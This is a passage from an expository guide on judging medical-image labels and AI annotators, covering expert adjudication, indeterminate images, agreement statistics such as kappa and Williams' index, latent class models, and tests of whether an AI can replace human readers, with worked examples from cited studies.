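*Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence* shows how reviewing only disagreements can favour the AI. A panel of three experts assessed photographs of patients' teeth for problems with their braces. Where the AI disagreed with the panel, another expert made the final decision after seeing both answers. Every case this expert reviewed had counted as an AI error, so any change could only improve the AI's score. Nobody reviewed the cases where the AI and the panel agreed, though both might have made the same mistake. It would have been fairer to include a random sample of those cases and to hide which answer came from the AI.

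### Looking for evidence outside the image

A biopsy, an operation, a more detailed scan or the later course of the illness can sometimes settle a label on which readers disagree. A team that can get such evidence for only some of its images can still use those images to check whether its panel tends to be right.

Doctors seldom biopsy patients whose images look normal, so biopsies may never reveal findings that every reader missed. Follow-up covers more patients, but a tumour that appears two years later may not have been there when the image was taken.

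Outside evidence can also establish something different from what the readers were asked to judge. Suppose a CT scan shows a nodule that is invisible on the patient's chest X-ray. The X-ray should be labelled positive if the label means "this patient has a nodule" and negative if it means "a nodule is visible here". A team should choose between these meanings before it looks at the CT scans.

The original radiology report could be used to decide a disputed label, but it often conflicts with what people see in the image. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), 59% of the positive labels that annotators had settled on from the images were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive labels from the reports were negative in the image labels. These conflicts do not show which label is right, because the radiologist who wrote the report may have known the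 patient's history or left out findings that seemed unimportant.

### Calling an image indeterminate

Some images do not contain enough information for a yes-or-no label. Calling them indeterminate is honest, but the team must then decide how to score readers who were asked to answer yes or no. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show how much that decision can matter in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*.

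In one study, 51 Hungarian high-school students, none with medical training, labelled 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. Each student labelled the X-rays once alone and once with an AI, in random order and 28 days apart. In the AI session, students gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a heat map, and then gave a final answer.

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. The study counted grade 0 as negative and grades 2 to 4 as positive, and treated grade 1 as indeterminate. Its 50 X-rays came from a public repository, which had labelled 25 as grade 0 and 25 as grade 2 or above. The researchers trained the AI on other X-rays from the repository, then chose these 50 so that the AI would be wrong on 15, judged by the repository's labels, because students would have had few errors to catch with a nearly perfect AI.

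A new panel of one radiologist and two radiologists in training then graded the same X-rays without seeing the earlier labels. They first worked separately, then met to discuss the X-rays they had not unanimously labelled positive or negative.

| | Panel: negative | Panel: indeterminate | Panel: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repository: negative (25)** | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| **Repository: positive (25)** | 0 | 9 | 16 |

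The panel found 23 of the 50 X-rays indeterminate. The next table shows how much the AI seemed to help for each set of labels and images the researchers used. The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with the AI divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect.

| Labels used for scoring | Images | Accuracy without AI → with AI | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repository** | All 50 | 60.4% → 65.3% | 1.23 | 0.002 |
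| **Panel, indeterminate images left out** | 27 | 78.4% → 80.8% | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| **Panel, indeterminate counted as negative** | All 50 | – | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| **Panel, indeterminate counted as positive** | All 50 | – | 1.11 | 0.271 |
| **Repository, only images the panel could classify** | 27 | – | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| **Repository, only images the panel found indeterminate** | 23 | – | 1.37 | < 0.001 |

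The gain from using the AI was clear when measured against the repository's labels, but half as large against the panel's. The smaller gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis, although two secondary tests found a small benefit.

The last two rows help explain the difference. On the 27 images that the panel could classify, the AI's effect was about the same whichever labels the researchers used. The other 23 images accounted for more than 70% of the students' net improvement by the repository's labels. After seeing the AI's answer, students changed 116 of their answers on those images to match the repository and 26 to conflict with it.

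An AI trained on the repository's labels moved students' answers towards those labels on images where another panel saw no clear answer. The students may have been picking up the repository's conventions, or the AI may have recognised faint signs of disease that the panel was unwilling to diagnose. The study's results fit both explanations, but later X-rays showing which knees got worse might help to distinguish them.

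The treatment of indeterminate images also changed which mistakes students seemed to make, although their behaviour was the same in both analyses. When those images were excluded, all the wrong AI answers that students accepted were missed disease, but when the images were counted as negative, 247 of the 354 wrong answers they accepted were false alarms.

The panel's labels may be no better than the repository's. Its members gave higher grades on average (1.43 compared with 1.22), so the two groups of experts may simply have graded by different standards, with the panel giving a 1 where the repository's readers gave a 0. Baltay and colleagues accept this possibility and claim only that their conclusions depended on which expert labels they used. The panel's discussions were also not entirely consistent, because X-rays with identical sets of initial grades sometimes received different final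 grades. Since the researchers had excluded X-rays that the repository graded 1, every 1 from the panel necessarily counted as a change.

The study was also small. Only 6 of the 27 classifiable images were negative, so a student who labelled every image positive would have scored 77.8%, about what the students scored without the AI. How teenagers respond to a deliberately imperfect AI is a poor guide to how radiologists would respond to a good one.

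### Dropping disputed images

Agreement within the knee panel was low before its members conferred. Fleiss' kappa was 0.181 on the five grades and 0.381 on positive versus negative. It was 0.517 on the 27 images left after the researchers dropped the indeterminate ones.

Kappa rose from 0.381 to 0.517 when the images that the panel found hardest were left out of the calculation; no one had corrected any labels. Baltay and colleagues therefore warn against treating 0.517 as the panel's overall reliability.

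Any team can raise kappa by deleting images on which the raters disagree. In the running example, the AI and the unassisted reader disagree on 80 of 1,000 images and have a kappa of 0.59. If the team deletes half of the images in each kind of disagreement, kappa rises to 0.75. If it deletes all 80, kappa rises to 1. Two programs that labelled images at random would also reach 1 if the team kept only the images on which they agreed.

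Some teams nevertheless filter images by agreement on purpose. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Mihai and Groza, 2025) describes a method for preparing photographs of the retina on which annotators outline the damage caused by diabetes. For each photograph, the software calculates kappa between each pair of annotators, treating every pixel as an item. It discards the work of any annotator who agrees poorly with too many of the others. If agreement among the rest is still too low, it discards the photograph.

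Their reason is that experts differ in experience, specialist knowledge and fatigue, and that the resulting label errors can make an AI trained on them perform worse. This is a reasonable concern. When two annotators make unrelated errors, the labels they agree on are more likely to be right, so a filtered training set may well contain a smaller share of errors.

Mihai and Groza did not test whether their agreement filter makes labels more accurate. They demonstrated it on two photographs, each outlined by an expert and a less experienced eye doctor. The average kappas were 0.42 and 0.17. They suggest a threshold of about 0.4, so the filter would presumably remove the second photograph. On that photograph, kappa was zero for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are the only sign of mild disease. The expert may have seen some that the other doctor missed. If so, the filter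 would remove an early case because it was hard to read, and an AI would lose an example it particularly needed.

The annotation tool also shows annotators the areas that an AI has marked as possible lesions. Annotators who accept the same suggestions will agree more, so the photographs they label are more likely to pass the filter, whether or not the suggestions were correct. If the AI missed a lesion and only one annotator noticed it, the photograph is more likely to be discarded.

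Filtering images by agreement is more dangerous in a test set than in a training set, because the images left are mostly easy and scores on them overstate performance in practice. It's safer to exclude images for reasons that don't depend on the labels, such as blur, and to choose those reasons in advance. A team that also filters by agreement should report how many images it dropped and what kappa was before filtering.

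Relabelling disagreements as "uncertain" can inflate kappa too. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.15 on atelectasis. The researchers then combined two annotators' labels, marked every disagreement as uncertain, and obtained kappas of 0.76 to 0.87. But the value for atelectasis could be as low as 0.14, depending on how they treated the uncertain labels.

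### Keeping the spread of opinions

A team can avoid many of these problems by storing every reader's label. A majority label of "positive" looks the same whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2, but a 5–0 vote deserves more trust.

Elangovan and colleagues examined labels for 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently and three other radiologists had also labelled. Averaged across the findings, the three matched the majority label of the five about 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five had split 3–2. Close votes were common for some findings. For example, the five split 3–2 on whether the heart was enlarged in 142 of the 500 X-rays.

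Random guessing would match a 3–2 expert majority about half of the time, so images with that split barely help distinguish a good reader from a bad one. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement, which keeps the disputed images in the study and shows how much they affect the score.

The split among readers is a useful measure of uncertainty only if they worked without the AI. If they saw the AI's label first, they could vote 5–0 because all five deferred to it. The number of readers also matters because a 2–0 vote is much weaker evidence of certainty than a 5–0 vote.

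### Inferring the truth from three or more raters

A simple vote gives every rater equal weight, even if one is much more accurate than the others. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene described a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing any of the true labels. It works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the majority label of each image as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity by comparing their labels with those guesses.
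3. Use the estimates to calculate the probability that each image is positive, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the new probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the results stop changing.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why it usually takes at least three raters to estimate prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity from the labels alone. With two raters and two categories, the table has three independent counts but there are five unknowns (prevalence, plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater). A third rater raises the number of unknowns to seven, but there are then eight possible patterns of labels, which give seven independent counts, just enough to estimate all the unknowns.

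The method was applied to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had checked the X-rays for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated sensitivity** | 76% | 64% | 75% |
| **Estimated specificity** | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| **Chance of thickening if only this radiologist reports it** | 27% | 6% | 27% |

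The last row follows from the published estimates. A simple vote would call all of these men negative, but the model assigns a substantial probability of thickening when only the first or only the third radiologist reported it. The model therefore estimates that 5.4% of the men had thickening, compared with 4.5% by majority vote. The estimates are imprecise because so few men were positive. For the first radiologist, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 55% to 98%.

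Weighting raters in this way can produce more accurate labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in a simulation of three annotators labelling products. When the annotators' error rates depended on the true category, as image readers' error rates usually do, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88% of the correct labels and majority voting recovered 79%.

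These models usually assume that raters' errors are unrelated, which Walter and Irwig call dubious in practice, partly because doctors with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. In Walter and Irwig's own results, the second radiologist may really have been less accurate, or the other two may have looked better because they made the same mistakes.

Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, calculated how far shared errors can distort the estimates. In one example, 5% of people had a disease, and each of three raters missed 10% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of healthy people. When two raters' errors were as closely related as her method allowed, the estimated miss rates were 0% for those two and 25% for the third, whose errors were independent.

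### Counting the AI's opinion more than once

Showing readers the AI's labels creates this kind of dependence. Suppose a team feeds three sets of labels into the model, one from an AI and two from readers. As in an earlier example, half of the images show a finding, the AI is 80% accurate, the readers are 85% accurate when they work alone, and all errors are initially unrelated. In the assisted version, each reader copies the AI's label on a random half of the images.

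| | Unassisted: true accuracy | Unassisted: model's estimate | Assisted: true accuracy | Assisted: model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 80% | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| **Each reader** | 85% | 85% | 82.5% | 88% |

With a large enough sample of unassisted labels, the model correctly estimates the accuracy of both readers and the AI. With assisted labels, it estimates that the AI is nearly perfect, although the AI is the least accurate of the three. Because both readers copied from the AI, its labels predict each reader's labels better than the readers' labels predict each other. The model cannot represent copying, so this agreement raises its estimate of the AI's accuracy.

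The model is also far too confident when all three raters agree. They agree on about 751 of 1,000 images, and about 66 of those labels are wrong, whereas the model predicts fewer than one error. But it gives too little weight to dissent. When both readers reject the AI's label, neither can have copied it, and they are right 89% of the time, compared with the model's estimate of 67%.

Testing how well the model fits these labels would not reveal the problem, because the model can reproduce the counts exactly. The fit can be tested with four or more raters, and Torrance found that adding an independent fourth rater also made the estimates less biased. But a poor fit can have other causes, and Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss related errors.

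Combining raters' votes can produce the wrong label even when each rater's true accuracy is known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. A method that used the correct error rates but treated the three votes as independent chose the wrong label.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that as votes are added, methods that assume independence can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label if the people and AI systems checking it share a persistent bias. They also show that asking more reviewers whether an existing label is correct may never expose the error, whereas asking for a new label sometimes can. It is therefore better to have the next reader label a disputed image without seeing the AI's label than to ask whether that label looks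 right.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes grouping raters whose errors may be related, and requires at least three groups whose errors are unrelated to one another. Two AI systems from the same family would probably belong in one group. The paper also suggests accounting for each item's difficulty, which for medical images could depend partly on image quality.

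The AI and every reader who saw its labels would also form a single group, however many readers there were, so a team can't use the method with assisted labels alone. If it recorded readers' labels before showing them the AI's, it can use those, with the AI as one more rater. Otherwise, it needs new labels from at least two readers who have not seen the AI's output and whose errors are not closely related for another reason, such as having trained together.

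## Judging the AI against the agreement among human readers

An AI that never made a mistake could still have a kappa of only 0.46 with a radiologist, because it would disagree whenever the radiologist was wrong. To interpret an AI–reader kappa, a team needs the kappa between unassisted readers on the same images.

*Reliability of Machine and Human Examiners for Detection of Laryngeal Penetration* reports both a program's agreement with human examiners and the examiners' agreement with one another. The program and three people checked X-ray videos of patients swallowing for food or liquid entering the airway. The program's agreement with each person was "substantial", except in one session with a novice physician, when it was "moderate". The novice also had only moderate agreement with an experienced examiner in that session, and with their own labels from the other session, which suggests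 that the lower agreement came from the novice's labelling rather than a lapse by the program.

### The ceiling on an AI's kappa

Suppose that readers have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85. A flawless AI will then agree with a reader on 85% of images. If half of the images show the finding, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.70. If 10% show it, the AI labels 10% positive and the reader 22%, so chance agreement rises to 0.724 and kappa falls to 0.46.

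| Compared with one reader | Kappa at 50% prevalence | Kappa at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawless AI** | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| **AI that is right on 95% of images** | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| **Another reader** | 0.49 | 0.26 |

A team that required a kappa of 0.80 with a reader would reject even the flawless AI at either prevalence.

The table also shows why both kappas must come from the same images. A hospital might measure an AI–reader kappa of 0.46 on its routine images and compare it with a published reader–reader kappa of 0.49 from a balanced test set. The AI would seem slightly worse than a radiologist, even though it made no errors and the hospital's own readers would have had a kappa of 0.26 with each other on those routine images.

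Another mistake is to compare the AI with the readers' consensus, but the readers only with each other. The majority of three such readers is right on about 94% of images. At 50% prevalence, an AI that is no better than a single reader would have a kappa of 0.61 with that majority, and would seem better than the readers, whose kappa with each other is 0.49. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* reports agreement among three physicians and agreement between an AI and the physicians' average. It also reports a test of whether the AI and the physicians were interchangeable, which is a fairer comparison. With kappa, the simplest remedy is to calculate the AI's kappa with each reader and average the results.

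### Agreeing with readers more than they agree with each other

At 50% prevalence, the AI that is right on 95% of images has a kappa of 0.63 with a reader, while two readers have a kappa of 0.49 with each other. If all errors are unrelated, any AI that has a higher kappa with readers than they have with each other must be more accurate than they are. But an AI can also reach a higher kappa by learning mistakes that readers share.

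Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images are misleading, and that the finding is present in half of those 200 and half of the other 800. Readers are right 45% of the time on the misleading images and 95% of the time on the others, so each reader is still 85% accurate overall. An AI trained on many such readers' labels learns to give the most common answer, so it is wrong on all 200 misleading images and right on the rest.

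| Compared with one reader | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Another reader** | 85% | 0.65 |
| **Flawless AI** | 100% | 0.70 |
| **AI that learned the shared mistakes** | 80% | 0.74 |

The least accurate of the three has the highest kappa. A high score relative to the readers means that the AI gives the answer a typical reader would give. Checking whether that answer is right requires evidence from outside the group of readers. Many labelling teams want only a typical reader's answer, and several methods test whether an AI can supply it.

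### Williams' index

Williams' index, which dates from 1976, divides the AI's average agreement with the readers by the readers' average agreement with each other. With r raters in total, including the AI, the formula is:

Williams' index = (r − 2) × (sum of the AI's agreement with each reader) / (2 × sum of the agreement between each pair of readers)

*Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection* applied the index to outlines of a layer of the eye. According to the paper, a value above 1 means that a rater agrees with the others at least as often as they agree among themselves.

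In *Image Perceptual Similarity Metrics for the Assessment of Basal Cell Carcinoma*, six people and a program rated similarities in the colour of skin cancers. The average kappa was 0.65 between two people and 0.64 between the program and a person. Williams' index, the ratio of the second average to the first, is 0.64/0.65 = 0.98, so the program agreed with people about as well as another person would.

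The index depends on the measure of agreement. With raw agreement, a program that calls every image negative can score above 1 when a finding is rare. If prevalence is 10% and each reader is 85% accurate, the program agrees with a reader on 78% of images, while two readers agree with each other on 74.5%, so the program's index is 1.05. With kappa, its index is zero. However, the kappa-based index becomes unstable when its denominator, the readers' kappa with each other, is close to zero.

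### Interchangeability

*How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard method* explains the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski's test of interchangeability, which uses a difference instead of a ratio and requires no reference standard. Researchers measure how often readers agree when all use the current method, then how often they agree when one uses the new method and the other the current one. If the frequency of agreement and the types of disagreement are similar, the methods are interchangeable.

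*MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* used the test to see whether a simplified set of scans could replace the usual one. To apply it to an AI, one puts the AI in place of the reader who uses the new method:

individual equivalence index = reader–reader agreement − AI–reader agreement

For the AI that is right on 95% of images, the index is 74.5% − 81.5% = −7 percentage points, so replacing a reader with the AI would reduce disagreement. A positive index would mean disagreement increased. The team should decide beforehand how large an increase it can accept, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The back-pain researchers bootstrapped their interval, computing both agreement rates from the same resampled patients each time.

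Squared differences can replace agreement rates when readers measure a quantity, such as the volume of blood the heart pumps. *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow* used them to compare an AI's readings of heart ultrasounds with those of three people. Its coefficient is the AI's mean squared difference from the people minus the people's mean squared difference from each other, all divided by half the second mean. If the means were 14 and 16, the coefficient would be (14 − 16)/8 = −0.25, and the negative sign would mean that the AI differs from people less than they differ from each other.

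The test assumes that the current readers are good enough to be the benchmark. If they agree on only 60% of images, an AI that agrees with them on 60% is interchangeable with them, but a hospital may not want more labels of that quality. Because the index uses raw agreement, the program that calls every image negative would also pass.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether an AI can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators, and they recommend 50 to 100 labelled items. For images, it works as follows:

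1. Set one reader aside.
2. On each image, see whether the AI's label or that reader's label matches more of the remaining readers. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate the share of images on which the AI does at least as well as the reader, and the share on which the reader does at least as well as the AI.
4. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the reader's share minus an allowance, ε, for the AI's lower cost. If so, the AI beats that reader.
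5. Repeat for every reader, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

If three readers are each right on 85% of images and an AI is right on 95%, the AI does at least as well as the reader it is compared with on 97% of images, and that reader does at least as well as the AI on 90%. With enough images, the AI would pass even without an allowance.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, because expert labels are expensive. This is very lenient for medical images. With three readers and yes-or-no labels, the gap between the two shares equals the gap in raw agreement, which is 7 points in this example. An ε of 0.2 therefore allows the AI to agree with readers up to 20 points less often than they agree with each other. With a sample of 300, an AI that was right on only 70% of images would probably pass, although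 the readers are right on 85%. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers can justify them, and set ε to zero when testing whether an AI outperforms people. An ε at or near zero seems a better default where a wrong label could harm a patient.

They also prove that an AI gets the best possible score by always giving the majority label for each image, so it can score higher by learning mistakes that most readers share. They acknowledge that an AI that gives every image the most common label can pass, because it ties so often. To correct for this, they give more weight to images whose majority label is rare.

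The experiments included images of skin lesions, which undergraduates had scored for features such as asymmetry and the number of colours. Two of the four models passed, and the models did better on colour than on shape. Those models are now old, and matching undergraduates does not show that an AI could replace a dermatologist.

### A newer version, and how current models do on images

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item, which large imaging projects can rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The software repeatedly resamples the items and draws three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for those labels, replaces one label per item with the AI's, and calculates alpha again. By default, the AI passes if the replacement raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by no more than 10% in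 at least 95% of the samples.

If readers have an alpha of 0.49, disagreement is 0.51 and alpha may fall by about 0.05. Putting in the AI that is right on 95% of images would raise alpha to about 0.58. The next table applies all four methods to invented AIs, assuming samples large enough that sampling error does not change the verdict. In every case, the readers are right on 85% of images.

| | AI right on 95% | AI right on 80%, with the readers' shared mistakes | AI that calls everything negative | AI right on 70% |
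|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevalence** | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| **Reader–reader agreement** | 74.5% | 82.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| **AI–reader agreement** | 81.5% | 87% | 78% | 64% |
| **Williams' index, raw agreement** | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| **Interchangeable within 5 points** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Alternative annotator test, ε = 0.2** | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **AltRA-Test** | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

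The AltRA-Test does best here because it corrects for chance and has a narrower margin. But it also passes the AI that learned the readers' mistakes, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can detect errors that the AI and the annotators share. They advise against using it if alpha among the human annotators is below 0.2, because even random labels can pass when people barely agree. The test also needs larger samples for yes-or-no labels. In simulations with 200 items, it accepted 82% of AIs that were better than the human annotators when there were two possible labels, and at least 98% when there were four or more.

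Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 with at least one style of prompt. Five of the datasets contained images, none of them medical. On photographs of everyday objects, alpha among the human labellers was 0.88. Replacing one of the three human labels with Gemini 3.7 Flash's raised it to 0.90, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.74. No model passed at judging how well captions described photographs.

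The photographs of objects also had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test's results. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging evidence for the test, but people were right about 94% of these labels, so few shared mistakes were possible. Results depended more on the task than on the model. A model's success with everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence that it could stand in for a specialist reading mammograms, and a hospital would have to run the test on its own images.

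### RPAD and RRAD

Doctors often list several possible diagnoses. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) designed two measures for such lists in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*. Seven resident physicians and eight language models each gave three diagnoses for 360 written conversations with simulated patients. A program then matched diagnoses that meant the same thing but were worded differently, and it classified 98% of pairs correctly.

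The "precision" between two raters is the share of all pairings of their diagnoses that match, and the "recall" is the share of cases with at least one match. RPAD, or relative precision of algorithmic diagnostics, compares the AI's precision with that of the experts:

RPAD = [(1 − H) × highest AI–expert precision + H × average AI–expert precision] / [(1 − H) × lowest expert–expert precision + H × average expert–expert precision]

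RRAD uses the same formula with recall. H is a "hardness" setting between 0 and 1. At H = 1, only the averages count. If each rater also gives a single diagnosis, both measures reduce to Williams' index with raw agreement. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15 on a single diagnosis, so it matched the physicians 15% more often than they matched each other.

At H = 0, the formula divides the AI's highest agreement with any expert by the lowest agreement between any two experts. A single expert who often disagrees with the others can therefore lower the agreement every AI needs to pass. Suppose an AI agrees with individual experts on 55% to 65% of cases, and pairs of experts agree on 60% to 85%. The AI scores 0.65/0.60 = 1.08 and seems fit to join the panel, although its highest agreement with any expert is only slightly above that of the pair who agree least. All eight models passed this version for a single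 diagnosis, including three that scored only 0.88 on the average version.

Kopanichuk and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa. DeepSeek-V3's kappas with the physicians completely overlapped the physicians' kappas with each other, whereas RPAD and RRAD remained well separated. The researchers concluded that kappa is too coarse to tell models apart, partly because it uses only the first diagnosis on each list and counts synonyms as disagreements.

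The need for several diagnoses cannot explain this, because DeepSeek-V3 stood out on their own measure with only one diagnosis. Correcting for chance does not explain it either. If physicians agreed with each other on 50% of cases, the AI agreed with them on 57.5%, and chance agreement was 5%, the kappas would be 0.47 and 0.55, and the AI's relative advantage would grow slightly, from 15% to 17%.

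Synonyms are a more plausible cause. If one physician writes "arrhythmia" and another writes "heart rhythm disorder", ordinary kappa counts this as a disagreement. But this is a problem with the labels, and merging synonyms before calculating kappa would fix it.

The comparison was also uneven, because the kappas were reported separately for each pair of raters, while RPAD and RRAD summarise all the pairs in one ratio. Dividing by the experts' average changes every model's score by the same factor, so it can't distinguish between models that raw agreement fails to distinguish. If an AI agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, its kappas should overlap with theirs. A fairer test would merge the synonyms, divide the average AI–expert kappa by the average expert–expert kappa, and give a confidence interval. For yes-or-no labels on images, which involve neither lists nor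 synonyms, the study gives no reason to abandon kappa.

### Finding out who was right

All of these methods count every disagreement with a reader against the AI, even when the reader was wrong. A team with a reference standard can check whether the reader was right. Goh and colleagues' Singapore study used biopsies as the standard for the 250 women with cancer and mostly two years of follow-up for the 250 without.

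| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disagreements with the AI** | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| **AI right, all disagreements** | 55% | 63% | 67% |
| **AI right when only the AI reported cancer** | 67% | 72% | 73% |
| **Reader right when only the reader reported cancer** | 80% | 72% | 63% |

The last two rows, calculated from the published counts, are more useful than the overall share. Whichever side reported cancer was usually right, so in this set of images it would have been a mistake to let either the AI or the consultants overrule the other automatically.

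These disagreements appear to come from the session in which readers could see the AI's output. The AI's sensitivity exceeded each group's by an amount that can be calculated from the counts. Adding that amount to each group's assisted sensitivity gives the same AI sensitivity, 79.6%, for all three groups, but adding it to the unassisted sensitivities gives values from 71% to 78%. The 55% therefore describes cases in which consultants had seen the AI's answer and still disagreed. If they had not seen it, the AI might have been right in a larger or smaller share of the disagreements. The 319 disagreements involved only 145 women, so the difference between 55% and an even split may be due to chance.

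The counts also imply that assisted readers' kappas with the AI were about 0.67 for consultants and 0.61 for both groups of residents. The study's published kappas for that session differ, at 0.71 for consultants and 0.62 and 0.60 for residents, so they probably measure agreement between readers. If so, consultants agreed with the AI slightly less than with each other, although the AI was right on about 85% of the mammograms and the consultants on 84%.

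Shared mistakes would explain this. Without the AI, consultants had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 96%. If their errors had been unrelated, their kappa would have been about 0.45, but it was 0.66. They seem to have missed many of the same cancers. That would have made them look more reliable and counted against an AI that found those cancers.

The share of disagreements in which the AI is right also depends on prevalence. Half of the women in this study had cancer. If 1% had it, and the AI and the consultants performed as they did here, the AI would be right in only about 19% of disagreements, because most would be false alarms by the AI. When they disagreed about a woman who had cancer, though, the AI would still be right more often than the consultants. A team should therefore report missed findings and false alarms separately, and reweight them to the prevalence it expects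 in practice.

Separating images on which the readers were unanimous from those on which they split also helps. Suppose again that three readers are right on 85% of images and the AI on 95%, with unrelated errors. The AI is then right 77% of the time when it contradicts a 2–1 majority, but less than 10% of the time when it contradicts all three readers. If it is right much more often than that against unanimous readers, the readers probably share mistakes. A team without a reference standard for every image could start by seeking biopsy or follow-up results for the images on which the AI contradicts all the readers, since adjudication by similar readers may only repeat the mistake.

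## Deciding whether the labels pass and reporting the result

Teams usually decide whether labels are good enough by comparing kappa with a verbal scale or a pass mark. Both are easy to apply, but neither accounts for how common the finding is, which mistakes do the most harm, or whether readers had seen the AI's labels.

### The Landis and Koch scale

Landis and Koch's 1977 scale has three bands below "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60): "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "slight" (up to 0.20) and "poor" (zero or less). According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020), Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but recommended the scale as a useful guideline.

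Calling a kappa of 0.60 "moderate" and one of 0.61 "substantial" exaggerates the difference, because sampling error is usually much larger than 0.01. In the running example of 1,000 images, the unassisted kappa of 0.59 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.68, which covers both categories. The assisted kappa of 0.84 has an interval of about 0.79 to 0.90. The assisted labels therefore pass a threshold of 0.80 if the team looks only at the estimate, but not if it requires the whole interval to be above the threshold.

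### Why 0.80 is a different test for each task

Readers need to be much more accurate to reach a pass mark of 0.80 when a finding is rare. The table shows the accuracy two readers need if their sensitivity equals their specificity and their errors are unrelated.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity and specificity needed | Errors each reader can make per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 94.7% | 53 |
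| **10%** | 97.9% | 21 |
| **5%** | 98.9% | 11 |
| **1%** | 99.75% | 2 or 3 |

A team could lower the pass mark for rare findings, but it still would not know which errors the readers make. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a tumour and the readers' errors are unrelated. Two cautious readers who each miss 5 of the tumours and never raise a false alarm have a kappa of about 0.90. Two other readers are more sensitive and each miss only 1% of the tumours, but they wrongly flag 5% of the normal images, or about 48. Their kappa is only 0.48, so they fail while the cautious pair passes. Yet many screening programmes would prefer the sensitive pair if a second test could quickly rule out the false alarms.

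For graded labels, the result depends on how kappa weights disagreements. Suppose two readers use four equally common grades, agree on 70% of images and are one grade apart on the rest. Their kappa is 0.60 without weights, 0.76 with linear weights and 0.88 with quadratic weights. If the pass mark were 0.80, for example, the labels would pass only with quadratic weights.

### The case for a pass mark

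Even an arbitrary pass mark can be useful if the team sets it in advance. A team that has spent months on a set of labels will be tempted to find reasons to accept them, and a pass mark already in writing makes that harder. In its 2022 guidance on detection software, FDA recommends that the study protocol include success criteria and says that specifying the analysis in advance is key to convincing evidence.

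A pass mark also helps expose unclear instructions. Frequent disagreement between readers who work separately gives the team useful information, whichever reader is right. If the Copenhagen chest X-ray study had run a pilot with a pass mark, the team would have had to find out why one radiologist marked atelectasis so much more often than the others before anyone labelled thousands of images.

These are good reasons to use a pass mark for unassisted labels in a pilot. The team can decide how accurate the labels need to be and calculate the corresponding kappa, instead of borrowing 0.80. If it needs a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 for a finding with 5% prevalence, the formula from the section on prevalence gives a kappa of about 0.61. A lower kappa suggests the readers are less accurate than the team needs, or prevalence is lower than it assumed. A higher kappa does not prove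 the readers are accurate enough, because shared errors also raise kappa.

The argument is much weaker for assisted labels, because readers can reach any pass mark by copying the AI. A high kappa is then weak evidence that they understood the instructions.

### A rise from 0.454 to 0.810

*RDMA* (Wu, Cross and Sun, 2025) shows how easily a rise in agreement can be mistaken for a rise in quality. The paper describes software that uses language models to find mentions of rare diseases in hospital notes. The same problem arises when people correct image labels with an AI's help.

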